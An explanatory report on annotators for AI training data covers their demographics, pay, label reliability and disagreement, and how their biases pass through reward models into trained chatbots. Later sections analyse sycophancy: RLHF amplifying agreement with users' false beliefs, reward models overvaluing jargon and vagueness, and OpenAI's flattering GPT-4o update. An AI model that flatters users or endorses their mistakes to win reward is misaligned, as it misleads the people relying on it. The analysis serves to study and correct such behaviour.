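Annotators rarely represent the people who will use the model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the crowd workers whose preferences Anthropic collected for a 2022 assistant. All lived in the US, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Better-paid work attracts a different group. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees struggling to find work. A panel of lawyers recruited from this group might include few with a busy practice.

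Researchers often don't report who their annotators were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers usually reported the number of items and how the researchers found annotators, but often left out the annotators' training, language skills, pay and background. To check the model's output, 12 members of the team, from master's students to professors, went through 72 tasks by hand. This took an estimated €6,300 of staff time, or almost €90 per task, so using staff isn't cheap either.

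### What their work costs

Hourly pay for annotation ranges from about $1 to $400. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) reports paying crowd workers in line with Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour, to compare pairs of news articles. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports $12 an hour for crowd workers in the US and UK. Pay can vary within a project. *SafeTutors* (2026) lists $5 an hour for people who checked whether examples were valid, $10 for crowd workers with science degrees and $15 for doctoral students with teaching experience.

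American contractors don't necessarily earn much more. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

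Rates are much higher for people with qualifications. Mercor, one of the best-known data vendors, offers graduates with a few years' experience $50 to $60 an hour in its job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But pay for expertise depends heavily on the vendor. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate for law work was $141 on one platform and $20 on another, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs. Part of the gap may come from platforms recruiting in different countries.

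Mercor shows how large this market has become. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and had more than five million experts in its network. Only about 30,000 work in a given week, by Mercor's own count in 凤凰网's feature on its contractors, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% coming from companies that build foundation models and about two-thirds going to contractors.

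A Mercor customer therefore pays about $1.50 for every dollar that an annotator receives. If the developer of the legal assistant wants 1,000 model answers and each takes a lawyer three hours, the answers would cost about $635,000 at the $141 rate and $90,000 at the $20 rate, assuming the same markup. A sensible first step would be to buy 50 answers from each platform, have another lawyer check them, and fine-tune a small model on each set.

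Chinese developers are becoming more careful buyers, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). They have started to calculate the return on data, run experiments that leave out one vendor's data at a time, and blacklist vendors with messy data. Prices in China can also be high, at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of how someone used an app and about 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete work task. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants Chinese model developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia next year.

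### What shapes a label

The same person can label the same answer differently if the task changes, most obviously if the instructions change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of asking annotators which answer is more "helpful". One may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. They can disagree even if each applies their own meaning carefully and consistently. Training might help, but 87% of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

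The design of the task also affects the labels. Annotators usually have to choose an answer even if they have no opinion. In ordinary opinion surveys, adding an "I don't know" option changes the results dramatically. People's answers also depend on the order of the options and the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

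Time pressure and fatigue make shortcuts more tempting. Many vendors give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the surveyed workers who were given one said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Unstable work can have a similar effect. 凤凰网 describes a contractor, identified as Katya, whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she started. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes to join a training call, and she then worked until she had to sleep. She graded chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English, on criteria such as whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

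Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs matter most when a question has no objective answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators' demographics affected what they called offensive, and their political attitudes affected what they called sexist. Comparing countries is harder still, because the same survey question often measures different things in different cultures. If French and Indonesian annotators score the same answer differently, they may value different things or have understood the question differently. Adding annotators from each country would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

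### Correcting a machine's labels

To save time, many projects now show annotators a label from a model and ask them to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well this works with 2,784 crowd workers in the US. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

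They varied three things at random:

- Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, and the other half also had to enter the right one.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Marking every figure as wrong would have given 57%. How often they noticed an error depended on its type:

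| Error in the suggested figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the written rules | 31% |

Most workers therefore caught errors they could see in the table, but most missed errors that required understanding the rules. Not understanding the rules could also lead them to reject good labels. Only 21% of workers accepted one figure that was correct for a technical reason. In legal data, this suggests that crowd workers would notice a misspelled case name much more often than a rule from the wrong state.

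Contrary to expectation, workers who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more suspicious afterwards than those who saw three correct ones, and the bonus did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most workers had no chance of winning it, so a larger one might still work. As the researchers had predicted, having to enter the right figure made workers accept more wrong figures. But it also made them reject fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

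Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. Workers aged 35 and over also missed fewer errors than younger ones. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers who check a model's output themselves may overlook mistakes, because they tend to think well of AI. This is a reason not to rely only on the developer's staff, although the experiment did not include any.

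The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people less accurate. It was also too short to show much about fatigue. However, an earlier study that Beck and colleagues cite found that errors are more systematic when people correct a machine's labels than when they label from scratch. Averaging labels from several annotators doesn't remove the errors they share.

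Annotators who secretly use a chatbot would create the same problem, and the developer wouldn't know which labels to check. 虎嗅网 mentions reports that some vendors have experts endorse synthetic data, which would mean the buyer pays expert prices for a model's work.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, even without a machine's suggestion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each answer scored from 1 to 5 by three to five people. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

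To find out why, they read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 more from each:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
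| Style | Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

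The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Researchers have often noted that annotators favour longer answers on average, but many people prefer short ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual tastes, not their mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a careless click could easily look like a preference for brevity. Their list of causes also has no category for inattention. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the model's answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant.

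### Ratings that may not reflect a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that some annotators have no preference to record. In a well-known 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types:

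- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot and might not form again tomorrow.
- A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or a misreading.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations that participants scored out of 100, contains 683 cases where one person rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

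Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 conflicts in which the request, answer and model were identical. They called 57% of these non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and 9% measurement artifacts, and saw a genuine preference in only one case. These percentages describe a small set of conflicting ratings, not ratings in general. The classification also depends partly on the subject, because they define a non-attitude as an unstable response to content that gives no basis for a preference. Unsurprisingly, all the conflicts over generic content, such as greetings, fell into that category. Inconsistent ratings of greetings also matter much less than inconsistent ratings of medical advice.

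The results for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, are more worrying. When the same person rated two differently worded versions of one request, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to nearly the same request in more technical language.

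The less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the pattern. Removing inconsistent people could then leave unusually strict annotators, and nobody has shown that this produces a better model.

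Inattention is unlikely to explain all of these inconsistencies, though it could explain some of the most extreme ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and the topic. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

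### What volunteers' votes capture and miss

Paid annotators usually judge requests that someone else chose, while volunteers can bring their own. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors. About 89% of the requests were in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older public collection. Visitors used the site's suggested requests less than 6% of the time, so the data mostly shows what they chose to ask.

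The data doesn't show who voted, because visitors to the site don't need an account. This encourages participation, but nobody can tell whether students or pensioners preferred an answer, or give more weight to groups that rarely vote. The site is popular in schools and universities, and science, technology and education together account for 32% of its topic labels. More than 1.5 million students are expected to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme, which could make the votes even less typical of the French public.

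Professional work is also scarce. The site may publish any request, so a lawyer has good reason not to paste in a client's contract. Law and justice make up 3.5% of the topic labels and health 3.2%, and many of those requests probably come from the general public. Some visitors write short questions to test the models instead of asking for help they need.

A vote shows only which answer someone preferred. Both answers may be wrong, and people may prefer one because it is longer, sounds more confident or is full of emojis. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge these problems and publish the data partly so that others can study them. For the legal assistant, the requests would be useful examples of how French speakers describe a legal problem, but the votes would be poor evidence of whether the advice was correct. The developer also has to check the terms of use, since answers from proprietary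 models and some open-weight models are available only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Developers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote and may discard the examples with the most disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out about 2,000 response pairs for this reason. Both practices make sense when a question has a correct answer. If a tenant has 14 days to respond to a notice but some annotators choose 30, a model trained on both answers will sometimes give the wrong one. These practices can also help on matters of taste, because the model still has to write a single answer, and bored annotators' random choices contain no information about what users want.

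Those who want to keep disagreement in the data reply that a majority vote can hide a large minority. If 55% of people prefer a detailed answer and 45% a short one, the developer should know that before making every answer long. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on majority choices will serve one kind of user. The majority may also be wrong when there is a correct answer. In the emissions experiment, 79% of workers rejected the figure that was correct for a technical reason, so a majority vote would have discarded the correct label. Beck and colleagues therefore recommend treating disagreement as a possible sign that an item is difficult or ambiguous.

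The amount of disagreement can't show which side is right about a particular dataset. If a share *p* of votes goes to the first answer, the chance that two randomly chosen votes differ is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

If half the annotators firmly prefer short answers and the other half firmly prefer long ones, two votes on the same pair will differ half the time. They will also differ half the time if nobody has a preference and everyone chooses at random. These cases can be told apart only by having the same people judge the same pairs again. Annotators with firm preferences will all repeat their votes, while about half of those choosing at random will change theirs.

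The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared ratings from different people, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared repeated ratings from the same person. Much disagreement may reflect real differences in taste even if many individual ratings are unstable. A developer can find out how much of each is in its data by having the same annotators rate a small share of items again a few weeks later. Repeating one item in 20 would add about 5% to the cost. This test won't catch people who consistently misunderstand the question, so it is also worth asking a few annotators to explain their choices.

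For the legal assistant, it makes sense to have a lawyer settle questions of law and to keep the full range of votes on length, tone and detail. In either case, the developer should store each person's label separately, because it can't recover individual labels from a combined one. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the datasets' creators had kept the individual ones.

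## How annotators' biases reach the trained model

Suppose a tenant tells the legal assistant that they think they have 30 days to respond to an eviction notice, when they have 14. The assistant may agree, even if its annotators never saw a question about eviction. Annotators' habits reach a model in two ways. When a model learns from demonstrations and labels, it imitates them, so it picks up the annotators' habits at roughly the strength they have in the data. When it learns from preferences, training can turn a slight bias in the data into a strong one in the model.

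### Learning the annotator instead of the task

In supervised training, the model learns to give a higher probability to whatever the annotator wrote, so it can learn the annotator's habits along with the task. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this using datasets in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models scored higher when they also received the annotator's identifier, and could recognise the most productive annotators from their examples. They often did worse on examples from people who had written none of the training data. If the same people write the training and test sets, the test can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the task.

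Those models were far weaker than current ones, but current models also pick up habits from small sets of examples. One open model kept producing a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A model can learn a habit like this whether people or another model wrote the stories.

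Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how closely a model copies the variety of the people it learns from. They used the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

*C* = Σ *p*(answer)²

If people split evenly between two answers, *C* is 0.5. If the ratio of the model's *C* to the people's is 2, the model effectively chooses from half as many answers as people do.

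They fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves much more than the respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started out too varied and others too repetitive, and fine-tuning moved both kinds towards the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

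|*C*(people) − *C*(model)| ≤ √KL(people, model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore also copy its variety. This is useful if the data comes from the right people. If three cautious lawyers write every demonstration for the legal assistant, close imitation will reproduce their caution along with their knowledge of the law.

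### From votes to a reward

Preference data affects the model less directly. Annotators' choices are used to train a reward model, and only the reward model's scores are used to train the model itself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace a bias through both steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong.

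Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores. If answers A and B have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal rewards give a chance of one half. Solving for the gap between the rewards gives

*r*_A − *r*_B = log(*P* / (1 − *P*))

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the tenant and 40% prefer the one that corrects the mistake. The reward model then learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in favour of agreeing. More annotators with the same lean would not shrink this gap.

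In the next step, the developer trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. In its standard form, training maximises

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL(new model, starting model)

The number *β* sets how hard training pushes for reward. For each request, the ideal solution is

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(*βr*) / *Z*

where *r* is the answer's reward and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore doesn't invent new answers. It takes the ones the starting model might already give and multiplies the chance of each by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

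Shapira and colleagues use this to work out what happens to any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief. Let *g* be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in how often the model shows the behaviour = Cov(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, even if annotators never meant to reward it.

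### How a small lean grows

Suppose the starting model agrees with the tenant 30% of the time, and the only difference in reward is the gap of 0.405. At *β* = 1, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e^0.405, or 1.5, and each correcting answer a weight of 1. The model now agrees

(0.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 39% of the time

The theorem gives the same result. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105, and dividing by *Z* = 1.15 gives a rise of 9 percentage points. At *β* = 5, the weight is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time, which is more often than the annotators preferred agreement.

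Random errors have a milder effect. If annotators click the wrong button on 20% of comparisons, the recorded preference for agreeing falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The gap shrinks to 0.241, but it still favours agreement:

| Training pressure (*β*) | Agreement, accurate labels | Agreement, 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% |
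| 10 | 96% | 83% |

Careless labels slow the model's drift towards agreement but can't reverse it unless annotators get more than half of the comparisons wrong. A developer who removes the careless labels without correcting the annotators' shared bias would make the model more sycophantic at the same *β*.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-*N*, which generates *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this method. In the tenant example, the program picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the *N* answers agrees, so with five answers it agrees 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the time. Only the order of the rewards matters, so flipping 20% of the labels would make no difference. The reward for real answers also depends on other qualities, such as clarity, which makes the effect weaker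 than in this example.

A model that is already sure of the answer shifts much less toward agreement. If it agreed with the tenant only 1% of the time at the start, it would agree only 7% of the time even at *β* = 5. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the model is unsure, and where the rest of the answer is also least likely to correct the user.

Knowing which answer most annotators prefer isn't always enough to predict whether training will make a model agree with users more or less. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with correcting ones, but the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1%. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But the Bradley–Terry model gives the fawning ones a reward of −4.6 relative to a correction, which pulls the average reward for agreement below zero. With very light training, at a *β* below about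 0.1, the model would agree less. With stronger training it would agree more, because the weights of the ordinary agreeing answers keep growing while the fawning ones nearly disappear. Shapira and colleagues prove that reversals in both directions are possible, so a developer who checks only average rewards can predict the wrong direction for a full training run.

### Testing the theory on real reward models

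Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a public test in which a simulated user pushes for an answer. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure. In others the user challenges the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

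On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections, which is often enough to matter. The largest reward model was no better than the smallest in this respect.

They then divided the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement and applied best-of-*N* to a different language model. As *N* grew, that model became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

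The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also differ in length or warmth, and the reward model could be responding to those differences. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

The experiment also starts with reward models that are already trained, so it tests only the link from reward to behaviour. The link from annotators to reward is supported by the proof, which assumes unlimited preference data, and by earlier evidence about people. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

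Annotators who share a user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. This should happen more often when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers than when a stranger judges them, though nobody seems to have tested this prediction. If the prediction is right, votes from a product's own users would be a riskier source of training data than votes from paid annotators, at least on questions of fact.

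As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − *λ* × (1 if the answer agrees, otherwise 0)

They calculate the smallest *λ* that stops training from increasing agreement and prove that it changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the tenant example, *λ* is 0.405, which equals the gap the annotators created, and the model would still agree 30% of the time. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy the model had before training.

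They did not train a model with this penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already found that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-*N*, so the basic idea works, but it is unclear what else a model loses. The developer also needs a program that detects when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. During training, the model may learn to agree in ways the program misses, such as leaving the user's mistake uncorrected.

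### Reward models that exaggerate human tastes

In the theory, the reward model learns the annotators' bias accurately and the damage comes later. Real reward models can also learn a stronger bias than people have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

In 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many public reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. But the answers also differed in other ways, so the answers with lists may often have had better content.

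Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature by having a language model add it to answers while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version replaced healthy blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis". They made 100 pairs of answers per feature, collected three human judgements on each pair, and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

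The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs overall. They most clearly favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did, and they disagreed with people more than half the time on those pairs. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 13% of those pairs. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less than people did. This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, because praising a user's question is different from endorsing a false answer, and a reward model could reward one without the other.

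Across the five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models probably learned a shortcut. If jargon appears slightly more often in winning answers, and is much easier to detect than accuracy, a model can lower its training loss by relying on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this by training reward models on data without the imbalance. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were also a different group from those behind Skywork, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups.

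The researchers showed that more data can change what a reward model favours. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. For lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued, the same training increased disagreement by about 4 or 5 points. A developer should therefore measure how much people like a feature before penalising it, because penalising a feature that people like creates a new bias.

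Replacing annotators with a language model doesn't avoid the problem, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support feedback from rules or models over feedback from people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three leading chatbots of early 2025 to judge the same pairs, the chatbots chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

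### Why chatbots overuse certain words

Chatbots use some words far more often than people do, and "delve" is the best-known example. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the cause by comparing Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 before and after post-training. They gave each version the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and had it continue them.

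The word "underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words before post-training and 125 times after. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves. The largest ratios come from very small counts. For example, "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, but it had appeared only once or twice in the earlier version's 2.3 million words.

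Post-training includes demonstrations as well as preferences, so this comparison can't show which is responsible. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with 400 people. They recruited mostly from Africa because AI companies often recruit annotators in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts with the same content and similar length, one with more of the overused words. After the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of these words.

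Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made as many as 20. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested whether the share differed from zero when they should have compared it with 50%. Against 50%, their figures give a *z* of about 1.5, which is not statistically significant.

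The preference is also small compared with the effect it is supposed to explain. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096. To make "underscore" 29 times more common, a gap of that size would need a *β* of about 35, much higher than any in the table above. The true gap for one word must be even smaller, because the abstracts differed in many overused words at once. Either training optimized extremely strongly for the reward or something else contributed, and the demonstrations are an obvious candidate.

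An experiment today could also easily underestimate how much the annotators who shaped the first chatbots preferred the overused words. Many people now recognise these words as signs of a chatbot, a reason to dislike them that the early annotators didn't have. When the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of participants chose it. In an earlier study by Juzek and Ward, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants likewise preferred abstracts without the overused words when "delve" was among them. Preference training is a plausible cause of word overuse, but nobody has yet isolated its effect.

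### Familiar answers and the loss of variety

Chatbots also tend to repeat themselves. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a model may tell the same one five times. Researchers call this mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of it to typicality bias, a preference among annotators for text that feels familiar. They write the reward as

*r* = true quality + *α* × log *p*(answer)

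where *p* is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If *α* is above zero, annotators give extra credit for being typical. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula gives

new probability ∝ *p*(answer)^(1 + *αβ*) × e^(*β* × true quality)

Suppose annotators find three jokes equally funny, and a base model produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 5, the power is 4, and the shares become 87%, 11% and 2%. The chance of getting the same joke twice in a row rises from 38% to 76%.

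To estimate *α*, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated both the correctness and the overall helpfulness of each answer. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, annotators tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far larger than chance would produce.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A more familiar answer may also be clearer or better organised, in which case it deserves a higher rating. The estimate also uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so we can't use the measured *α* to predict how much variety a real model should lose. The HelpSteer result is therefore evidence that annotators lean towards typical text, but the size of the effect on trained models is an inference.

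*Verbalized Sampling* also suggests a remedy: asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by the paper's measure. But the method could help whatever caused the lack of diversity, so its success doesn't show that annotators were responsible. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking for a list of answers.

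Other evidence suggests that much of the narrowing can happen before preference training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of post-training. Every version wrote short stories, and the study measured how predictable these were to a base model from the other family. Supervised fine-tuning made one family's stories about 9% less surprising per token and the other's about 25% less. Preference training then barely changed these figures. Predictability is close to what typicality bias should increase, though it isn't quite the same as repetition, since a model could write a hundred different but predictable stories.

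They also tested whether training made the models favor predictable writing more when judging stories. No version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, but the test used only ten writing prompts, so the true change could have been about five points on the most different pairs. Training did make the models' judgments depend more on a story's length and on which story came first.

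Studies of other models disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which the stage that reduced variety most differed between model families, and another in which preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) links a related failure to training on instructions. When asked to choose evenly among several options, the models gave the same one more than 94% of the time.

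Preference training would reduce variety even if annotators had no typicality bias. If one joke's true quality is 0.5 higher than another's, then at *β* = 5 training multiplies the odds that the model tells the better joke by 12. If the starting model told the two equally often, the trained model would tell the better one about 92% of the time. Better annotators would not prevent this, so a developer who wants variety has to train for it or ask for it explicitly.

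### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best-documented public case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May.

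OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further.

This fits the theory well, because the direction of drift depends on the sign of the combined reward. Suppose the main signal gives flattery a reward of −0.5 and user ratings give it +0.4. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, flattery earns −0.41 and training reduces it. At 50% it earns −0.05, so the model still looks safe. At 60% it earns +0.04, and further training pressure makes the model more flattering. A change that seems harmless when tested alone can therefore make the total reward for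 flattery positive when combined with others.

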